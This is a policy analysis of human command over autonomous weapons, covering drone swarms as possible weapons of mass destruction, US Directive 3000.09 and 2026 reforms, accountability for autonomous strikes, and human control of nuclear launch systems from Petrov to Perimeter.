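To follow the law, a swarm's software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, often through smoke or leaves, and recognise when a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. Kallenborn doubted in 2020 that any system could do this reliably in the near future. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually do better than soldiers, because holding fire puts little at risk for them, they carry better sensors and they do not panic. Kallenborn replies that some of these advantages would require near-human judgement, and that armies would still be reluctant to lose expensive machines.

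Coordination could make mistakes worse, because a thousand drones in a swarm might all repeat one drone's mistake, whereas independent drones would make many separate ones. Kallenborn gives the example of a drone that mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports and passes them to the rest of the swarm as targets.

His description of these swarms as "inherently" indiscriminate is still too strong, because the danger depends heavily on where commanders use them. He accepts that future software might solve the problem, and that warships on the open sea are easier to identify than soldiers in a town. A swarm sent against a naval fleet far from other shipping might harm no civilians, whereas gas drifts with the wind however well someone aims it.

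Better recognition could itself make a swarm dangerous, because the swarm could tell people apart. Kallenborn warns that a government bent on genocide could use software to pick out members of an ethnic group.

### Massed artillery and the 1948 formula

The same reasoning could make massed artillery a WMD. Suppose an army fires 10,000 unguided shells into a city, 95 percent arrive and 5 percent of those hit someone. That gives 475 hits, slightly more than the undefended swarm in the table. An army can always add more guns, and a shell cannot recognise a civilian. Conventional weapons have also killed far more people than this, as in the American incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945, which killed roughly 100,000.

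Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who argues that conventional bombing "need not be as indiscriminate" as the attacks on Dresden and Tokyo, whereas indiscriminate harm seems built into WMD. Gunners can aim artillery at a military base away from civilians. But a swarm can also be used against a fleet at sea, so if the possibility of avoiding civilians keeps artillery out of the category, it should keep swarms out too. Unlike a shell, a swarm can wander after release, which is a good reason to demand tighter control over swarms but does not make them more destructive.

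Definitions based on the kind of weapon avoid this problem. A swarm armed with explosives is not a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, so it falls outside the category however many people it kills. Some definitions also include explosives, but these cover far more than swarms. US federal criminal law counts bombs and grenades as WMD, and prosecutors used that law against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. Kallenborn cites a review by the analyst Seth Carus that found 20 definitions of WMD within the US government alone.

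The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, which Kallenborn dates to 1946, covers a list of weapons and any future ones "comparable in destructive effect". Artillery is excluded because it already existed, but a drone swarm could qualify. Kallenborn finds the test too loose because an assassin can kill one person with either a biological toxin or a handgun. That reading is rather literal, since the drafters were plainly comparing new weapons with the atomic bomb and with chemical and biological weapons used on a large scale.

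It is harder to decide whether to compare a single drone or the whole swarm with an atomic bomb. One drone with a grenade-sized charge is far less destructive than an atomic bomb, so the swarm qualifies only if all its drones count as one weapon. The drones communicate with each other, which is a reason to count them together. But modern artillery batteries also share target data over a network, and few people would call a whole regiment one weapon. The formula is therefore consistent with Kallenborn's conclusion but doesn't require it.

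An explosive swarm also differs from traditional WMD in that it kills by blast and fragments rather than by disease, poisoning or radiation. Masks and vaccines therefore do not protect against it, and it leaves no contagion or fallout. Kallenborn concedes this difference and bases his case on the scale of the harm and the swarm's failure to distinguish civilians from combatants.

### What the label would change

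Two treaties would matter most, because they restrict WMD without defining the term. The Outer Space Treaty bans such weapons in orbit and on celestial bodies, and the Seabed Treaty bans them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. If the parties accepted Kallenborn's view, they could not station armed autonomous swarms in those places. Neither treaty would affect a swarm launched from a truck, ship or aircraft. Kallenborn wants the United States to declare these swarms WMD, but an American declaration would not bind Russia or China.

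No treaty bans weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as a single class, and calling an explosive swarm a WMD would not bring it under the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from armed groups, would need new wording to cover swarms. Attacks on civilians are illegal whether or not the swarm counts as a WMD.

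Kallenborn also expects the WMD label to influence decisions about going to war. He cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17 percent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 percent if the government used chemical weapons on its people. But the question was about chemical weapons, so it is weak evidence that people would react the same way to explosive drones that officials had called WMD, particularly after the false claims that Iraq had them.

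Enforcing a limit would be difficult, because the hardware looks the same whether or not a person has to approve the targets. Kallenborn proposes examining the code in captured drones and calculating a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the power of their munitions. He admits that a country facing a 1,000-drone limit might build a swarm of 999, but argues that this would still be less risky than a swarm of 10,000.

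## Who commands an autonomous weapon within armed forces

Even if the size of a swarm were limited, armed forces would still have to decide who may send it and who can call it back. They deal with those questions through command and control, which covers the authority to order force and the people, procedures and communications that carry out, limit or stop the order. A pilot in a cockpit exercises much of that authority at the moment of attack. When software selects the targets, people have to exercise it earlier, possibly from several different places.

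### Four powers of command

Command over an attack includes four powers, which need not belong to the same person:

- authorising the mission, or deciding to send the weapon at all
- setting its limits, such as the area, the duration, the kinds of target and the payload
- approving a particular attack
- stopping an attack or recalling the weapon

Drone crews in Ukraine already divide control of a weapon among several people. A typical mission with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS. A pilot flies it, an operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to attack. Better software could replace the pilot while the commander still decides whether to attack, or it could make that decision as well.

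The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" do not specify what power a person holds. Someone in the loop who approves an attack may have studied the target for an hour or only tapped "confirm" on the software's suggestion. Someone on the loop has little power to stop an attack that takes two seconds, or any attack once an enemy jams the link. "Out of the loop" suggests that nobody is in charge, but somebody still authorised the mission and set its limits, which could be ten minutes over empty sea or a week over a city.

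### Control or judgement

Campaigners for new law usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. They generally mean that a person should understand the weapon and its surroundings, decide on individual attacks and be able to intervene. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely in 2018 with two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A weapon sent against soldiers because they are fighting should therefore hold fire if they surrender. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. Someone who presses a button without understanding the machine would not have control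 in this sense.

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. American officials have also argued in Geneva that control differs from judgement, since an operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises very little judgement.

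Someone can press a button without exercising judgement, and a commander who judges carefully at launch may have no way to act on a later change of mind. Authorising the mission and setting its limits can be enough to meet the American standard, whereas campaigners usually want someone to approve each attack or at least be able to stop it. The Geneva drafts combine "judgement" and "control" in one phrase.

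The payload affects how useful each command power is. No one can stop an attack once a drone has released gas or fire, so control depends almost entirely on decisions made before release.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense applies its standard through an approval procedure in Directive 3000.09. The procedure has four stages:

1. The armed service or agency that wants the weapon classifies it. An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it falls under an exemption or an earlier approval.
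2. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to non-targets and keeps the weapon within its intended time and area. If the weapon cannot keep within them, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
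3. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research official's place, and the three must approve the weapon again. They look for realistic tests, trained operators, clear controls for switching functions off, a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures, and a finished legal review.
4. Commanders in the field must use the weapon as its approval allows. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, it needs a new senior review.

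The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
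- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks, by firing at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, also by firing at objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The exemption for non-lethal force is the only one that lets a weapon choose its own targets without an operator supervising it. A drone that searched for other drones and disabled them with microwaves could qualify. It would still have to pass the ordinary acquisition and legal reviews.

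The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, though it is sometimes mistaken for a ban. When the current version came out, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the department has never said so directly.

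### What the directive omits about payloads

The procedure does not depend on the class of payload, so an autonomous drone with an incendiary charge would follow the same path as one with an explosive charge. Whether the force is lethal or kinetic matters only for the exemption on non-lethal weapons. Officials would consider treaty bans during the legal review and should reject an autonomous chemical weapon at that stage.

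The list of changes that require a new senior review does not include the payload either. Suppose the officials approve a drone that attacks armoured vehicles with explosives, and an army unit later replaces the explosive with thermite but keeps the same targets, software and mission. The unit would need a legal review of the modification, but the three senior officials might never see it. They could still reasonably demand better tests for a more dangerous payload when they first review a weapon, because the directive ties its testing standard to the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

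Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any individual weapon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided rare outside evidence in October 2026. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance.

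Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to support a percentage for the whole department. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February.

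### The 2026 targeting doctrine and NSPM-11

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV republished its report. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under this shift, people would no longer approve attacks but could still stop them. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

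The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output and holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their areas, whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more software could prevent mistakes, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd, which would support human judgement without replacing it.

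Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That same month, Hegseth praised the counter-drone system at White Sands for targeting and eliminating threats autonomously. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Hegseth was using the word loosely.

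President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, so its 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. No updated version was publicly known by early December, though the department could have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The White House defines that chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which would exclude software that gives orders on its own authority.

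President Trump's national security AI memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations). But its clause on commanders' accountability lists only obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It does not explain who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people abroad.

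### Bills in Congress

A later president can replace a memorandum, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so some senators want to put the rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would keep the American phrase about human judgement but specify more of what that phrase requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, end its attack and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The committee would also give more testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

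The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed. The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on how much harm a failure could do to people, but it doesn't state what a person must do at each level. An approval would expire after three years, which is stricter than the directive. The bill also omits the exemption for non-lethal force against objects, so a microwave drone that could avoid senior review today would probably need it under the bill.

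In other respects, Coons and Reed would loosen the rules. They would exempt supervised defences against sudden attacks wherever the weapons are, while the directive limits this exemption to bases and vehicles with people in them. They would also allow an exemption for a lethal weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary of Defense found it safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee in Congress objected within 30 days.

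The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon and would mainly tell it to update the directive. In the summer, Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. Both the committee draft and the Coons-Reed bill would keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would do

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command. Some combatant commands direct forces in a region, such as the Middle East, while others provide a service to the rest, such as transport. The available evidence suggests that the new command would mostly develop and supply autonomous weapons, although its name suggests that it would fight with them.

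Hegseth promised to give the new Autonomous Warfare Command "service-like authorities" and "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The American services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. Hegseth presented the command as an answer to slow purchasing, according to Army Times. He wants to move money and buying decisions closer to frontline units and test the technology in exercises and, where possible, in combat. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

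Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November contains the command's approved mission. The command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces and to "deliver persistent combat power". "Combat power" could cover operations, but most of the mission concerns supply. The Senate committee's separate proposal for a robotics command is clearer about operations, because it would have the weapons used "through other combatant commands".

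US Special Operations Command is a precedent for a mixed arrangement. It buys its own equipment, trains its own forces and normally places those forces under regional commanders, but it can run some missions itself when the president or the defence secretary orders it. If the new Autonomous Warfare Command follows that pattern, a regional commander would normally authorise the mission and set its limits. The new command would still strongly influence what the software could do, and therefore which limits a commander could set.

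The Pentagon expects the command to start work by 1 October 2027, and the details may change before it does. It plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January. It still needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers without a new law.

### Official policy in China, Russia and Britain

China emphasises the ability to stop a weapon once it has started. In a 2022 paper for the GGE, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that operate without any human intervention, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Most analysts think a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable. If so, a weapon with a working off-switch would be acceptable even if it chose its targets freely. It is unclear whether a drone that has lost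 its communications link would count as impossible to terminate.

Russia has told the same group that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, but that each state should decide how. It accepts limits on targets, time and area as forms of control, and it opposes a new treaty. If Russia's V2U attack drone really flies without an operator, such limits may be the only control people still have over it.

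Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It does not require a person to supervise every shot, and gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where waiting for a person could be fatal. The British position is therefore close to the American one, although Britain rules out a type of weapon while the United States sets a design standard.

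China and Russia have not published an approval procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09. Their statements to diplomats show which kinds of control they are willing to defend in public, but not which officer may send or recall an autonomous weapon.

### A drone that loses its link

A hypothetical case shows how the four powers can be separated. An American brigade commander sends a drone to destroy an enemy radar vehicle that an analyst has found. The drone carries an explosive charge and a microwave emitter that can disable electronics. The commander allows it 40 minutes inside a defined area. After 15 minutes, jamming cuts the link to the drone. The radar vehicle is no longer there, but the drone's sensors detect a truck with a tall antenna beside a clinic. The truck could be a military jammer or a telephone company's mobile mast, and nobody considered this truck when planning the mission.

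| Power | Before the link failed | After the link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the mission | The brigade commander sent the drone against the radar | The order still covers only the radar |
| Set limits | The commander chose the area and time, and designers fixed what the software could do | The limits remain, but nobody can tighten them |
| Approve the attack | The commander approved an attack on the radar | Nobody has approved an attack on the truck |
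| Stop the attack | An operator could do so over the link | Only the drone's own software can break off |

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, after losing communications, select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost contact with its operator should leave a truck alone if no operator had selected it. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen. Just Security describes Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb that could finish such an attack after losing their pilots' signal.

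The 2023 directive no longer contains the rule about lost communications, but this makes less practical difference than it seems to. If designers intend the drone to start choosing its own targets when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and the three senior officials would have to approve it. If the designers never intended this, an attack on the truck would be a failure that they had a duty to make unlikely. The older text was better in one respect, because it specified exactly what the drone must not do.

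The project would still need a senior review despite the drone's microwave emitter. To be exempt under the directive's flow chart, an autonomous weapon must "only" apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, and this drone also carries explosives. A unit would also need approval to add explosives to an exempt microwave drone, because commanders may not modify a weapon so that it falls outside its exemption.

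The directive does not forbid software to choose between the two payloads, provided that reviewers approve the arrangement and the result stays within the commander's intentions and the law. A commander could, for example, order the drone to use microwaves against other drones and explosives against the radar. People would make the important choice in advance, and the software would only match each target to a rule.

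The truck fits neither rule. Software with a general instruction to prefer the less lethal payload might use the microwave, but the beam could disable medical equipment in the clinic. The explosive might injure people in the street. Comparing those harms requires knowledge of the clinic, its patients and the military value of the truck. Under the law, the people who plan an attack should make that comparison as part of their precautions, but the commander could not have made it for a truck nobody knew about. A person should therefore choose the payload in such a case, so the drone has to wait for a link or return.

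### Whether anyone answers for the result

Suppose the drone attacks the truck anyway and patients die. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unfair to blame anyone for such deaths. In his view, a programmer who had warned the army about the weapon's limits could not be blamed for the weapon's unpredictable choice. The commander did not make that choice and could not have foreseen it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Other writers call the result a responsibility gap.

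Defenders of existing law reply that commanders remain liable because they chose to use the weapon. This argument is convincing when the danger was foreseeable. If the brigade commander had ordered the drone to attack any vehicle with an antenna, the attack on the truck would have followed from that order. A commander who knew that the software often confused civilian and military vehicles, and sent the drone near a clinic anyway, would also bear serious responsibility.

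The department's own definitions make it harder to claim surprise. The directive's glossary lists jamming, lost communications and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so the designers and reviewers knew of these risks even though nobody foresaw this particular truck. They must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels", which means someone has decided how much risk to accept and can be asked to defend that decision.

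It can be difficult to hold a commander criminally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The doctrine of command responsibility mainly covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for the decision to launch. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in attacks on civilians. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court, so a case against their officers would probably depend on their own military justice systems.

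Just Security raises the same difficulty about a drone swarm that arrives after its target, a tank formation, has scattered. If the swarm hunts down individual tanks and breaks the law in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible. The commander would have a better defence if the software had gone beyond the approved target than if the approval had been too broad.

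Human crews also cause deaths that lead to no criminal conviction. In 2015 an American gunship, with some of its communications out of order, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because investigators concluded that none of them had known it was a hospital. So the lack of a conviction does not by itself show that autonomy has created a gap in accountability. But investigators in Kunduz could identify mistakes by particular people. With an autonomous drone, they might find that everyone followed procedure and that the fatal error came from how the software handled an unusual scene.

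Even then, the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. Compensation would help the families but might not deter the next commander. An army could narrow the gap by naming in advance the officer who accepts the risk of each mission, including the risk from every payload on board. Investigators would also need evidence of what the software did. The records of target selection that the Senate committee proposed would provide this evidence if they survived the attack.

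## Who can order a nuclear launch when machines are involved

Governments let very few people order the use of nuclear weapons, while several officers may share command over an ordinary drone. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and no other official has to agree. Machines do much of the work before and after that decision, from detecting an incoming missile to guiding a warhead, mainly because there is so little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Once officers have detected and assessed the attack, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

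### From warning to launch

| Link | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the missiles | Officers judge whether the alarm is real |
| Decision | Computers predict where the missiles will land and display prepared attack plans | The leader decides whether to attack and picks a plan |
| Transmission | Networks encrypt the order and carry it to the forces | Officers send the order, and crews check its codes |
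| Launch | Computers store the targets and run the launch sequence | Crews turn keys or take equivalent steps |
| Flight | Guidance systems steer the missile | Nobody can recall a ballistic missile |

Automation matters more at some of these links than at others. Some machines advise, by showing people what seems to be happening or what they could do about it. Others transmit an order that somebody has already given. From 1967 to 1991, for example, the United States kept a few missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. If other communications had failed, a crew would have recorded the launch order and fired one of these missiles, which would have broadcast the order to the forces below. A machine that starts an attack would fire the weapons without an order from anyone, once its sensor readings met its rules for launching.

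Bad advice from software can be almost as dangerous as an automatic launch, because a leader with ten minutes to decide cannot check the raw data. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, warns that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on software whose recommendations look more objective than a colleague's. An enemy could also corrupt the software's training data, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. Suitable data is scarce because there are no records of a large nuclear missile attack, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real emergency.

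### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radars. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

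Petrov's job was to advise, and he had no authority to launch anything, although popular accounts sometimes suggest that he refused to fire. If he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors might still have rejected it, but they would have had to go against both the computer's warning and his advice.

A simple calculation shows why he was right to be suspicious, even of a very good system. Suppose that one alert period in 10,000 contains a real attack, and that the system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the quiet periods. These figures are invented. Over ten million periods:

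- Real attacks: 1,000, of which the system detects 999
- Quiet periods: 9,999,000, of which 9,999 produce a false alarm
- Share of alarms that are real: 999 ÷ (999 + 9,999) = about 9 percent

Ten out of eleven alarms are false because quiet periods are much more common than attacks. A machine that launched at every alarm would start about ten wars by mistake for each real attack it responded to.

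A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose both sensors have the same error rates and officers believe an alarm only when both give one. They would then face about 998 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 99 percent of alarms would be real, but they would miss two attacks in 1,000 instead of one. If the second sensor repeated even one in ten of the first one's false alarms, however, about half of the joint alarms would be false.

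Sensors are not independent if they depend on the same software or can be fooled by the same event. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning computers, and screens at several headquarters showed the same huge Soviet attack. Their agreement did not confirm the attack, because they all showed the same data. Officers dismissed the warning after checking the satellites and radars directly. Such checks take time, since a ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

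The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the odds from one in 10,000 to one in 100, an alarm from the same single sensor would be real about 91 percent of the time. No instrument measures those odds, so somebody has to estimate them, either an officer during the alarm or a programmer years earlier. Petrov judged the alarm false at a tense moment, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A program with a rule for tense periods might have treated it as real.

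### Perimeter and its crew

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear communications, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009), a book by the journalist David Hoffman. In their accounts it works roughly like this:

1. Senior leaders activate the system in a crisis. It is dormant in normal times.
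2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
3. The system checks its links to the General Staff. If they still work, it assumes that someone there can give orders, and it waits.
4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers act, command rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

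The Soviet military tested a command rocket in November 1984 and put the Perimeter system on duty soon afterwards. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service. Its current sensors, rules and crew arrangements are secret.

Former officials disagree about how much the crew mattered. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version that could launch without anyone in the bunker, and that the leadership rejected it. But some officials told American researchers in the 1990s that the system could fire by itself. No public document settles the question. Yarynich's account is the most detailed, though he defended Perimeter as a safeguard and had a reason to stress the crew's role.

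The word "automatic" therefore probably overstates what Perimeter does. According to Yarynich, it signals to the officers that the conditions for launch exist and transmits their order, but does not start the attack itself. However, the officers would be underground, cut off from their superiors, with instruments indicating that nuclear weapons had hit their country. They could refuse to launch, but they would have almost no way to check whether the instruments were right. The command rockets would also reportedly launch the missiles directly, so the crews at the silos would have no chance to refuse.

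### Authority granted before the attack

Predelegation means authorising someone in advance to use a weapon if stated conditions arise. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him in time. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander.

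Supporters of predelegation argue that it discourages a decapitating strike. If only one person can order retaliation, an enemy might hope to escape it by killing that person first, but that hope disappears if somebody else can give the order. Yarynich also argued in favor of Perimeter that it allowed Soviet leaders to wait, because a leader who believes that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on an alarm that may be false. This argument is serious when ten alarms in eleven are false, as in the calculation above.

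Delegating launch authority in case leaders are killed has two weaknesses. It increases the risk that someone will use that authority wrongly, and a broken communications link may look the same whether the leaders are dead or a cable has failed. The Soviet Perimeter system reduces the second risk by also requiring signs of nuclear explosions, but the sensors that detect them can fail too. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from its enemies, the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter an American president who did not know about it.

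In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, the American defence academics Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed something similar for the United States. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and that the country should consider an automated system based on AI. But the United States already has submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so its retaliation does not have to begin within minutes. An automated system would bring it little benefit in return for the risk of a mistaken launch. The case is stronger for a country whose forces and leaders are both easy to destroy, although such a country is also likely to have fewer independent sensors.

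Handing the decision to software would be an unusually rigid form of predelegation, because software can pause only in circumstances its designers foresaw. A submarine commander who opens a prime minister's letter can still question whether the government is really gone.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over nuclear weapons. They repeated the commitment in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement to the UN. The commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapon employment". The word "informing" extends it back to the warning stage, but the three governments have not published a list of the actions they consider critical. The American nuclear policy review of October 2022 used similar wording for presidential decisions to "initiate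 and terminate" nuclear use.

In 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. China made a narrower one that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This would rule out letting a machine start an attack, but it does not mention the warning system that informs the decision or the network that carries the order. Russia has joined neither pledge.

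In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The Senate committee's 2026 draft on autonomous weapons took up the idea again.

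Other developments in 2026 produced more statements than rules. The conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, told the UN on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India had taken the same position a year earlier. In December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but none of those nine states attended the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

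### Why nuclear-armed states rejected the 2025 resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), Mexico's resolution on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

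The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, had already made a similar promise in 2022. Speaking for all three, France said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then repeated that pledge. Japan and Switzerland, which have no nuclear weapons, shared part of this concern. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee,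 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). For instance, software that caught a false alarm sooner would give a leader more time. But the objection does not explain very well why a state would vote against the whole resolution, because states can keep people in control and still use AI to check warnings.

The other governments gave different reasons. According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. India said states did not yet agree on what the main concepts meant and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan complained that the text left out the nuclear risks of AI outside command systems and the differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and disclose information about them.

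RSIS plausibly suggests that the opponents also wanted to prevent new expectations about their conduct. A government can interpret its own pledge as it likes, but the resolution asks it to publish a policy, put it into practice and report on it voluntarily to other states. Most of the opponents keep their command systems highly secret. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

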